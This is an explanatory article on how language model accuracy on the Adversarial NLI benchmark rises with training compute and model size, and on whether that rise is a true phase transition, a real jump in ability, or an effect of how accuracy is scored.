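# Stepwise progress on Adversarial NLI during language model training

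## Adversarial NLI and how language models are scored on it

Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI) is a reading test for language models. Each item pairs a short passage with a statement, and the model has to label the statement as true, false or undetermined based on the passage. Nie, Williams and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and Facebook built the test from questions that strong systems of the time got wrong (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019). They designed it to stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks, on which new models were quickly reaching high scores.

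Language models tend to score no better than guessing on ANLI over a long stretch of training, or over a wide range of model sizes, and then improve. Some people describe the improvement as a step or a phase transition, meaning that something in the model changed abruptly. If they are right, it may be hard to predict when a model will reach a given score. People confuse the claim that the score stays flat and then rises with the claim that it climbs in several separate steps. The evidence for the second claim is weaker.

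### The task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how one statement, the hypothesis, relates to a given text, the premise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed annotators the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as a premise. The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from the caption, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the caption doesn't mention a stick or the dogs' age, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled contradiction because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

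That last label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. Human readers therefore disagree fairly often. In the resulting collection, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), five people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. ANLI's checkers agreed with the writer's label about 85% of the time, a rate similar to SNLI's. To score 100%, a model would have to match some labels that careful people dispute.

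### Three rounds of collection

By 2019 models did well on SNLI, partly because people word contradictions and entailments differently, and a model can learn those differences without reading the premise. When Nie and colleagues showed a model only the hypotheses, it still got 71% of SNLI right. To address this, Adversarial NLI had people write hypotheses meant to fool a model, which responded to each attempt.

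A paid writer saw a premise and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The current model classified the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why, and two other people checked the label. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie. The team discarded items without agreement, then trained a stronger model on the new data and began another round.

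In one item from round 3, the premise is a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." The label is entailment, since lampposts don't typically move, but the model predicted neutral.

| Round | Model under attack | What that model had trained on | Source of the premises | Development / test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 1,000 / 1,000 |
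| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others | 1,200 / 1,200 |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers adapted to a task by further training on labelled examples. MNLI is a more varied successor to SNLI, and FEVER is a fact-checking collection converted to NLI. In rounds 2 and 3, the system picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each turn so that writers would not just learn one model's quirks. The task became harder for writers, who needed an average of 3.4 tries in round 1 and 6.4 in rounds 2 and 3.

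Researchers may consult a benchmark's development set while they adjust their methods, but they keep the test set for the final result. In ANLI, both sets contain only items that fooled the model and passed the human check. The training set, about 163,000 items across the three rounds, also includes hypotheses that the model judged correctly. If a language model is given worked examples from the training set and questions from the test set, the examples and questions therefore come from somewhat different populations. This selection may also affect the shape of a learning curve, but that would need separate evidence.

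According to Epoch AI's *Adversarial NLI* page, results are usually reported separately for each round. An "ANLI" score that doesn't specify the round is hard to compare with other results.

### Chance level

With three labels in nearly equal numbers, random guessing scores about 33.3%. The round 3 test set has 402 entailments, 402 neutral items and 396 contradictions, so a model that always gave the same answer would score either 33.0% or 33.5%. Such a model can't be distinguished from one that guesses at random by accuracy alone. A model may also be changing internally during training while its accuracy stays near 33%.

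Models can also score below chance, which is 33%. BERT-Large scored zero on the round 1 test set, by construction. The RoBERTa models scored 19% on round 2 and 20% on round 3, even though each item had to fool only one of them. A model that makes similar errors could start below chance and pass through 33% as it improves.

A model can score above chance on ANLI without using the premises, because the hypotheses alone contain some clues to the answer. With the premises hidden, a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI and the other collections still scored between 43% and 50%, depending on the round. A similar model trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored between 29% and 33%, so a model apparently needs many ANLI examples to learn these clues. A general language model given a few examples in its prompt has less opportunity to learn them, but it still could.

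### Training a language model

Large language models learn mostly through pretraining, in which they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable. Pretraining loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens of unseen text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and at one in two the loss would be 0.69.

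A language model is trained in steps, each on one batch of text. During training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can later use to draw a learning curve. For example, each training run of the Pythia models, an open family built for studying training, takes 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. Each run produces 154 checkpoints, which are closely spaced in the first thousand steps and a thousand steps apart after that.

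Two training runs with the same design can end up different if they use different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five small Pythia sizes with nine further seeds each, for a total of ten runs per size. Such collections are rare because they are expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that a proper study, with 25 seeds, would cost about 10 million dollars, and used one run per model instead. The largest model in the ten-seed collection has 410 million parameters, and at that size scores on the harder multiple-choice tests stay at chance. Most learning curves for models big enough to do ANLI come from a single run.

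Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses. A good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, explain the factor of 6 in the formula. To process a token, the model does 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to 6. The formula leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and usually accounts for under a tenth of the total. For GPT-3, the paper's 175-billion-parameter model, training on 300 billion tokens comes to about 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

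### Asking the question

A base model has been pretrained to continue text but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. To test it on ANLI, researchers write each item as text whose natural continuation is the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with a short instruction. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples first. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit. The model's parameters don't change in either case, so any gain from the examples comes from reading them in the prompt.

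The examples demonstrate the reasoning and also show the model what task it is supposed to do. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a base model may struggle to work out the task from a short prompt. A poor zero-shot score can mean that the model cannot do the inference, or that it has not recognized that the question asks for one.

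The evaluator usually computes how probable each permitted answer is as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than letting the model write freely. If an answer is several tokens long, the evaluator adds the tokens' log-probabilities. The permitted answers depend on the answer format.

In a lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B and C, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the three letters. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested ANLI this way in *Lost in Inference*, with A for entailment, B for neutral and C for contradiction. The model must both judge the hypothesis and match its judgement to the right letter.

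In the cloze format, the model sees the question without the list of answers, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. This is easier for the model, but *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that an answer can be probable because it is correct or merely because it is a common phrase. Long answers are also at a disadvantage because each extra token lowers their total log-probability. Evaluators correct for these problems by dividing by length, or by comparing each answer's probability with and without the question. No single correction suits every test, and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, prescribes different ones for different benchmarks.

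GPT-3's ANLI prompt falls between the two formats. It contains the passage and the hypothesis, followed by "True, False, or Neither?", and the evaluator compares those three words. It is closest to what Qian and colleagues call a hybrid format, in which the options appear in the prompt without letters. The two main sources of ANLI scores for base models therefore used different prompts.

### From probabilities to a score

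Accuracy is the share of items on which the correct answer comes out most probable. It helps to write this in terms of the margin:

margin = log-probability of the correct answer − log-probability of the best wrong answer.

An item counts as right when its margin is above zero, regardless of the margin's size. Suppose that over three successive checkpoints the probability of an item's correct answer goes from 0.20 to 0.32 to 0.36, while that of the strongest wrong answer goes from 0.45 to 0.36 to 0.34. The margin rises from −0.81 to −0.12 to +0.06. Most of the increase comes between the first two checkpoints, but accuracy does not change until the third, when the item goes from wrong to right.

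A continuous score, such as the average probability of the correct answer, would show the whole climb. Qian and colleagues recommend such scores for tracking small models early in training. The example shows only that the flat stretch on ANLI could hide a steady climb, and finding out whether it does would require measurement.

### Three horizontal axes

ANLI scores can be plotted against any of three quantities, and a jump that appears against one may not appear against another.

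Checkpoints from a single training run give the cleanest measure of progress, because the model's size and design stay the same while the amount of training increases. Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, for 500,000 steps of 4 million tokens, or 2 trillion tokens each, and tested them on the round 3 development set along the way. However, training schedules usually lower the learning rate, the size of the adjustments at each step, towards the end. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not had that final phase, so it isn't equivalent to a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

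Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and tested the finished models. Each model gives one point on the chart, and the points are far apart. The two largest models have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a difference of more than thirteenfold. A score that rose gradually between those sizes would look the same on the chart as one that jumped.

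Training compute puts these two axes on a common scale but does not make them equivalent. By the formula above, the 8-billion-parameter model used about 9.6 × 10²² operations in its whole run. The 70-billion-parameter model had used the same number after roughly 230 billion tokens, a little more than a tenth of the way through its training. The two models did not necessarily have equal ANLI scores at that point.

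Of the three axes, release date controls for the least. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and the Llama 3.1 models that Madaan and colleagues tested in 2024, developers changed model size, the amount and kind of training text, and much of the training recipe, and evaluators changed the prompt. There are also few data points. Madaan and colleagues found that, apart from GPT-3's, no paper announcing a large language model had reported an NLI benchmark. A sudden rise between two release dates may reflect which models were tested more than how any of them learned.

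## ANLI scores by model size and during training

The 2020 GPT-3 paper still has the fullest set of ANLI scores across model sizes. Brown and colleagues tested their eight finished models on the test items from all three rounds, with zero, one, or 50 solved examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Round 1, 50 examples | Round 2, 50 examples | Round 3, 50 examples | Round 3, no examples |
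|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 32.1 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| 356 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 32.5 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 34.0 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 30.9 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 32.5 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 33.5 | 32.6 | 32.7 | 35.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 34.4 |
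| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 34.5 |

The seven smaller models performed at chance. A model that guessed on round 3's 1,200 items would score between about 30.7% and 36.0% in 95% of cases, and the range is slightly wider for the 1,000 items in each of rounds 1 and 2. The smaller models produced 63 scores across all rounds and prompts. Guessing would put about three of these outside the range, but only one, 36.0%, even reaches the edge.

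The 175-billion-parameter model scores 40.2% on round 3, about five standard errors above chance, so luck is an implausible explanation. Its other eight scores are much weaker. The best is 36.8%, on round 1 with 50 examples, and it drops to 35.9% on the 800 items that share no 13-word run with the training text. The round 3 score is 40.5% after the same exclusion. GPT-3 therefore departs from chance with only one model, on one round, with one kind of prompt.

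It is also odd that GPT-3 did best on round 3, where systems trained specifically for ANLI did worst. The best of those systems at the time scored 73.8% on round 1 and only 48.3% on round 3. Brown and colleagues do not explain GPT-3's result, and later models mostly return to the expected order.

Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the round 3 score with 50 examples rose by only 5.7 points, while the same two models' scores on three-digit addition rose from 8.4% to 80.4%. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 "shows signs of life" on round 3, which seems about right. The curve has only one raised point, though some early readers described it as stepped.

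### Other models from 2021 to 2023

*GLaM* (2021) contains a second series of sizes, from Google. GLaM models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers hold many alternative blocks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This adds parameters without adding much computation per token. With no examples in the prompt, the models scored 32.8% on round 3 at a base size of 0.1 billion parameters, 34.0% at 1.7 billion, 34.6% at 8 billion and 41.3% at 64 billion. Google's ordinary ("dense") models in the same comparison stayed at 34% to 35%, at sizes up to 137 billion parameters.

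The mixture-of-experts models follow the same pattern as GPT-3, with only the largest scoring above chance. Unlike GPT-3, the largest GLaM model reached 41% without solved examples in its prompt.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives scores for LaMDA-PT, another dense Google model with 137 billion parameters. Without examples, LaMDA-PT scored 39.6%, 39.9% and 39.3% on the three rounds, while the larger GPT-3 scored 34.6%, 35.4% and 34.5%. GLaM's dense model is the same size as LaMDA-PT but scored about five points lower on round 3. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine the score. The models were trained on different text, and the wording of the prompts may also have differed.

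The same paper reports scores for FLAN, a version of LaMDA-PT trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. Without examples, FLAN averaged 47.7%, 43.9% and 47.0% on ANLI's three rounds, four to eight points higher than LaMDA-PT, with no further pretraining. A base model's ANLI score can therefore understate how well the model would do after a little extra training.

Smaller models from these years stayed near chance, which is 33%. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) tested versions of Google's PaLM with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on round 3. Both models scored close to chance, whether they were given one example or several.

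*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared eight training runs of about 178 billion tokens each. One run used new text throughout, and the others repeated a smaller amount, down to 4 billion tokens seen 44 times. On a scale where chance is zero, no run scored above 3.2 on any ANLI round. Seven of the eight scored above 86 on the same scale on SciQ, a test of science questions, so the ANLI plateau includes models that had already learned a good deal. ANLI is also useless for comparing such models, because its scores did not reflect the differences in their averages over all tests, which ranged from 15.9 to 24.4.

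### Models from 2024 to 2026

By 2024, much smaller models were well above chance. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), from Microsoft, gives ANLI scores for nine models, each with seven examples in the prompt. The lowest is 42.5%, for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The GPT-3 model of that size scored between 32.6% and 33.5% with 50 examples. The Phi-3 report does not specify which ANLI rounds it used, so the gap of about nine points is approximate, but Phi-2 almost certainly did better. The Phi-3 report and *GLaM* are exceptions to the statement by Madaan and colleagues that only GPT-3's launch paper had reported an NLI benchmark.

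The newest scores are from November 2026. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight models on the test sets of all three rounds, using a prompt with no examples that asked for a one-word answer: entailment, neutral or contradiction. In the same month, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six models on round 3 in *The ROI of Small Examples*. They reported macro-F1, which scores each label for missed items and false alarms and averages the three results. A model that always gave the same answer would have an accuracy of about 33% but a macro-F1 of about 17%, so accuracy and macro-F1 scores can't be compared directly.

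| Model | Examples in prompt | What the score covers | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 7 | ANLI, round not given | 42.5 | *Phi-3 Technical Report* |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | ANLI, round not given | 47.1 | *Phi-3 Technical Report* |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 7 | ANLI, round not given | 52.8 | *Phi-3 Technical Report* |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 7 | ANLI, round not given | 57.3 | *Phi-3 Technical Report* |
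| GPT-3.5 | 7 | ANLI, round not given | 58.1 | *Phi-3 Technical Report* |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 0 | Average of three rounds | 51.4 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| OLMo 3 32B, base | 0 | Average of three rounds | 61.6 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | Average of three rounds | 57.7 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| GPT-4o | 0 | Average of three rounds | 71.4 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
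| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | Average of three rounds | 75.2 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 0 | Average of three rounds, first 400 items | 77.9 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | Round 3, macro-F1 | 46.5 | Perez and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | Round 3, macro-F1 | 60.0 | Perez and colleagues |

Within a family, larger models still tend to score higher. In each of the three families that Perez and colleagues tested, the larger model beat the smaller by 13 to 16 points without examples. The two OLMo 3 models, which share their training data, are 10 points apart. Across families, scores follow size much less closely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored below GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also favoured one answer more strongly than any other system in the study, which may partly explain its low score.

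The averages also hide large differences between rounds. After a correction for favoured answers, OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3. In late 2024, Madaan and colleagues found no finished model above 70% on round 3, including Llama 3.1 405B. A model that averages 75% in 2026 could still score below 70% on round 3.

The newer scores could be inflated if the models saw ANLI during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found the premises of 72% of round 1 items, 71% of round 2 items and 34% of round 3 items, but only 18 of the 719 hypotheses long enough to search for. Most of the premises come from Wikipedia, so this is the expected result if the training text included Wikipedia but not the test. Madaan and colleagues concluded that items overlapping with the training text did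 not noticeably inflate their own models' scores. Both searches looked for exact wording and would miss a paraphrased copy of the test.

Clues in the hypotheses are a more serious problem, at least for scores around 40%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked the models to label the hypotheses without the premises. OLMo 3 32B, which had not been trained specifically on ANLI, kept about 30% of its lead over chance, which implies a score of roughly 42%. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone scored 42.8% on round 3.

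GPT-3's 40.2% is below both figures. It might reflect some ability to compare a statement with a passage, or patterns that GPT-3 picked up from the hypotheses in its 50 examples. Running GPT-3 with the premises hidden would help separate these explanations, but Brown and colleagues report no such run. The same doubt applies to the first few points of any rise on ANLI, but much less to scores of 60% or 70%. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from ANLI items, the models that answer without first reasoning lost at least 70% of their lead over chance.

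### Scores during a single training run

The main evidence on how ANLI scores change during training comes from two training runs by Madaan and colleagues, one of a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Both models use Meta's Llama 3 architecture and were trained on a mix of web pages, code and reasoning data. At each checkpoint, the models answered round 3 items after seeing four solved examples. Madaan and colleagues chose the examples at random once and reused them at every checkpoint, so changes in score can't come from changes in the examples.

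The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve after about 250 billion tokens and passed the score of BERT fine-tuned for the task after about 500 billion. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* lists a supervised baseline of 43.5% for round 3. If Madaan and colleagues' BERT score is near that, the model gained about ten points as its training text doubled.

Madaan and colleagues report that the smaller model improved slowly and never scored above chance on three other NLI tests, including SNLI and MNLI, which are easier than ANLI. They give no ANLI scores for it in the text. The finished Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which trained for much longer, does better, and they conclude that models this small improve on NLI fairly late in pretraining.

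They say that progress on the five tests overall came "steadily during training, albeit with some fluctuations". They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of checkpoints. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs in which the later checkpoint did better, minus the share in which it did worse. Tau would be 1 for a score that rose at every checkpoint and near 0 for one that varied at random.

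For the 70-billion-parameter model on ANLI, tau was 0.67 for accuracy and 0.47 for the log-likelihood of the correct answer, a continuous score. The later checkpoint had the higher accuracy in about five out of six pairs of checkpoints, and the better log-likelihood in about three out of four. ANLI was the only one of the five tests on which the continuous score was less steady than accuracy. Madaan and colleagues call the tau values low and doubt that the tests suit comparisons between closely spaced checkpoints.

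The plateau at the start cannot explain a value as low as 0.67. It takes up 250 billion of 2 trillion tokens, or an eighth of the run. Suppose the checkpoints are evenly spaced, and accuracy varies at random over that eighth and then rises without a single slip. The only uninformative pairs are those with both checkpoints on the plateau, so

tau ≈ 1 − (1/8)² ≈ 0.98.

Something later in the run must have lowered tau. A gradual climb with a lot of noise would do this, as would a quick rise followed by a noisy plateau over a little more than half the run. A staircase with three flat stretches of equal length and a jump between each would also give a tau of about 0.67, because a third of all pairs would fall within the same stretch. That exact shape does not fit an onset at 250 billion tokens, but it shows that tau gives little information about the shape of a curve.

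### Does the rise begin at a certain amount of compute?

The GPT-3 models and the two Llama-style runs used very different mixes of size and training text. Training compute gives a rough way to compare them. By the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter model had used

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (250 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ operations

when its score began to rise.

| Model and stage of training | Compute (operations) | ANLI result |
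|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B, finished | 2.3 × 10²² | At chance |
| 8-billion-parameter run, end | 9.6 × 10²² | Slow progress on NLI, no ANLI figure given |
| 70-billion-parameter run, 250 billion tokens | 1.05 × 10²³ | Starts to improve |
| 70-billion-parameter run, 500 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²³ | Passes fine-tuned BERT |
| GPT-3 175B, finished | 3.1 × 10²³ | 40.2% on round 3 with 50 examples |

The 8-billion-parameter run ended just below the amount of compute at which the larger model's scores began to rise. GPT-3 13B ended far below that level, and GPT-3 175B at three times that level. This suggests that ANLI scores may start to rise at around 10²³ operations, whether the compute goes into a bigger model or more text.

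This is a weak test, however, because the two largest GPT-3 models are so far apart in training compute that an onset anywhere from 2.3 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²³ operations would have fitted them equally well. By the same formula, GPT-3 175B passed 1.05 × 10²³ operations after about 100 billion tokens, a third of the way through its training. An ANLI score from that point would have been informative, but Brown and colleagues report scores only for finished models. The onset for the 70-billion-parameter model is also a round number from a single run.

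The tests also differed in the number of examples given (50 for GPT-3 and four for the Llama-style models), the answer format, and the set of items. Any of these differences could change the point at which a score first rises above chance.

Training text is probably the biggest problem with treating 10²³ operations as a general threshold. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens of heavily filtered web text and text written by other models. That took about 7.5 × 10²² operations, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter run, yet the *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives its ANLI score as 52.8%. Microsoft also trained the model further to follow instructions. FLAN shows that such training can add several points, but it is unlikely to account for all of a lead of almost 20 points over chance. So 10²³ operations may be a fair guide, to within a factor of a few,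 for base models trained on ordinary web text up to about 2024, but not every model needs that many.

### One step or several

None of these results shows more than one step on ANLI. The GPT-3 and GLaM series each have only one model clearly above chance, and showing a second step requires at least two separate levels above chance. Scores for models from different developers fall at many levels between about 40% and 78%, but they do not show how any one model improved during training.

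The training run of the 70-billion-parameter model could in principle contain several steps, but of the two milestones that Madaan and colleagues mention, only the first, at 250 billion tokens, is a change in the curve itself. The second, at 500 billion tokens, is the point where the curve crosses the BERT baseline's score. If that baseline had been three points higher, the second milestone would have come at a different time, with no change in what the model learned.

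The larger run by Madaan and colleagues gives evidence of one plateau, which ended at about 250 billion tokens and was followed by an uneven rise. If there were a second step, accuracy would level off above chance, say at 45%, for many checkpoints before rising again. They do not describe such a pause. The evidence would be more convincing if a second run with a different seed paused at about the same score, but they trained only one model of each size.

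More curves like this one would help, but many of the models built for studying training are too small. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, used roughly 2.2 × 10²² operations, about the same as GPT-3 13B, so its ANLI curve would probably be flat throughout. OLMo 3 is a better candidate because its developers publish both checkpoints and the training text. With five examples in the prompt and the correction for favoured answers, the finished 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models score 50.2% and 60.8% on round 3, so each must have risen above chance at some point during training.

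## Five explanations of a jump

The ANLI score of the 70-billion-parameter model began to rise only after about 250 billion tokens. A curve like that has five main explanations. The model may have learned something new abruptly. It may have been improving all along, but accuracy was too coarse a measure to show it. The jump may be due to chance. The score may combine many skills that the model learned at different times. Or the model may have already been able to judge the items and only then learned how to give its answer.

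People who call the jump a phase transition usually mean that the model learned abruptly. The term comes from physics, where it has a stricter meaning.

### Phase transitions in physics and in training

A phase transition is a change from one behaviour to another, as when water freezes. Physicists vary a control parameter, such as temperature, and watch an order parameter, which measures the structure that differs between phases. For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, which is how much the atoms' spins line up. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes first-order transitions, in which the order parameter jumps, from continuous transitions, in which it changes suddenly but without a jump, for example by starting to grow from zero at a definite temperature.

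Strictly, a phase transition is a point where the system's free energy stops being a smooth function of quantities like temperature. The free energy is

F = −T ln Σ exp(−H(c)/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over every configuration c, with energy H(c). In a model magnet with finitely many spins, this is the logarithm of a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so it is smooth everywhere. Only an infinite system can have a true phase transition. A finite one just changes more steeply as it grows. If N spins always point the same way, for instance, their average magnetization in a field h (in suitable units) is tanh(Nh). A thousand spins switch direction over a range of h a thousand times narrower than one spin does, but still smoothly. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) points out that the general argument for the infinite limit is not a rigorous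 theorem, and that some physicists have tried to define phase transitions for finite systems.

The strict definition of a phase transition doesn't apply to a language model, because the model has finitely many parameters and researchers test it at a limited number of checkpoints. The number of training steps or tokens can still serve as the control parameter. There can also be an order parameter if someone can identify the structure the model is acquiring and measure it. ANLI accuracy is a poor candidate, because a model can gain points through inference, by using clues in the hypotheses or by understanding the prompt better.

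*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses the term in this looser way. Two internal measures of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model jumped together between training steps 256 and 512, after roughly 0.5 to 1 billion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model needed about 250 times as many tokens before its ANLI score moved. An internal jump is therefore evidence about ANLI only if it happens around the time the ANLI score moves.

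Emergence is a broader idea. It is the appearance, in larger or longer-trained models, of an ability that trends in smaller ones did not predict. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define it by comparing smaller models with larger ones. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, calls this the most used definition in the academic literature. Wei, Tay and colleagues require only a dramatic change in behaviour that could not be predicted from smaller models, which they also call a phase transition. Their definition does not specify what happened inside the model.

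### Abrupt learning

One of Wei and colleagues' examples, Word in Context, resembles ANLI. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 and another large model, Chinchilla, scored no better than chance, even at about 5 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3's basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which shares that design, later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

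Wei and colleagues suggest that a threshold could exist because a task with several reasoning steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out in order. They don't think the threshold has to be a fixed model size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, possibly because of better training text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) places the threshold at a level of pretraining loss instead. The small Phi-3-mini's good ANLI score is therefore compatible with abrupt learning.

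In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) define an ability as emergent if its score improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve at the same time, and the model is then learning some structure in the data that those tasks depend on. The order parameter is a measure of that structure.

In one experiment, a small model was trained on an invented language with a grammar and rules about which things can have which properties. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the rules linking subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost zero to perfect, and soon afterwards it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences. Later it began to learn which descriptions fit which things. It reached 30–35% accuracy on that check, though the pairs it had seen would have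 supported 20% at most, so it must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

Percolation, the theory of how links join up into large clusters, could explain why the inference starts abruptly. The training text can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every thing and every property, and a line between two dots when the text has paired them. If the text mentions a man walking, a stoic man, a lawyer walking and a telephone ringing, but never a stoic lawyer, a path still runs from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic". A model that follows such paths can infer that lawyers may be stoic, but not that telephones may walk, because no path connects "telephone" with "walk".

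Now let there be E things and K properties, and let each possible line be present with probability p. A thing has lines to about pK properties, and each of those has lines to about pE things. Going out and back therefore multiplies the number of things reached by about p²EK. If that number is below 1, paths soon die out and the dots form small separate clusters. If it is above 1, paths keep branching, and one cluster takes in a sizeable share of all the dots. The threshold is where the number equals 1:

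p_c ≈ 1/√(EK).

Each class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, which puts the threshold at about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. The model sees new pairs at a steady rate throughout training, but they support very few inferences before the threshold and many after it. The transition is continuous because the big cluster starts from nothing and grows roughly in proportion to p − p_c. On a chart, its size would bend sharply upward at the threshold without jumping.

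The formula also implies that the onset should scale with √K, so four times as many properties would double the training needed. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern for the check on descriptions. But for unscrambling sentences with descriptions, the onset scaled with K^1.5, which they can't explain. ANLI is probably more like unscrambling, because it draws on many things a model has learned. It is also unclear what the dots and lines would stand for in ANLI, so for now the percolation model shows that abrupt learning is possible but doesn't predict when it should happen.

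If abrupt learning explains the jump on ANLI, the margin should start rising faster at the onset, as accuracy does. The same change should appear at a similar point in a second run on the same data, because the model has to learn the same structure. Items that depend on that structure should improve together, and rewording the prompt should make little difference.

### An effect of the score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

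Their mathematical model starts from a loss per token that falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters N. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α below zero,

where c is a constant. If an answer counts only when all k of its tokens are right, the probability of success is roughly p^k. With five tokens, a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the success rate from 3% to 59%. Their experiments with GPT-3 on arithmetic fit this pattern.

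ANLI requires one choice among three, so this multiplication doesn't apply. But accuracy still depends on a threshold, because an item counts as right only when its margin is above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which accuracy is the probability that a smoothly changing score exceeds a fixed cutoff.

A threshold on each item produces a plateau for the whole test only if something also keeps many items below the threshold at the same time. If the items' margins are instead spread widely around zero and all drift upwards, some items will cross zero at every checkpoint and accuracy will climb from the start.

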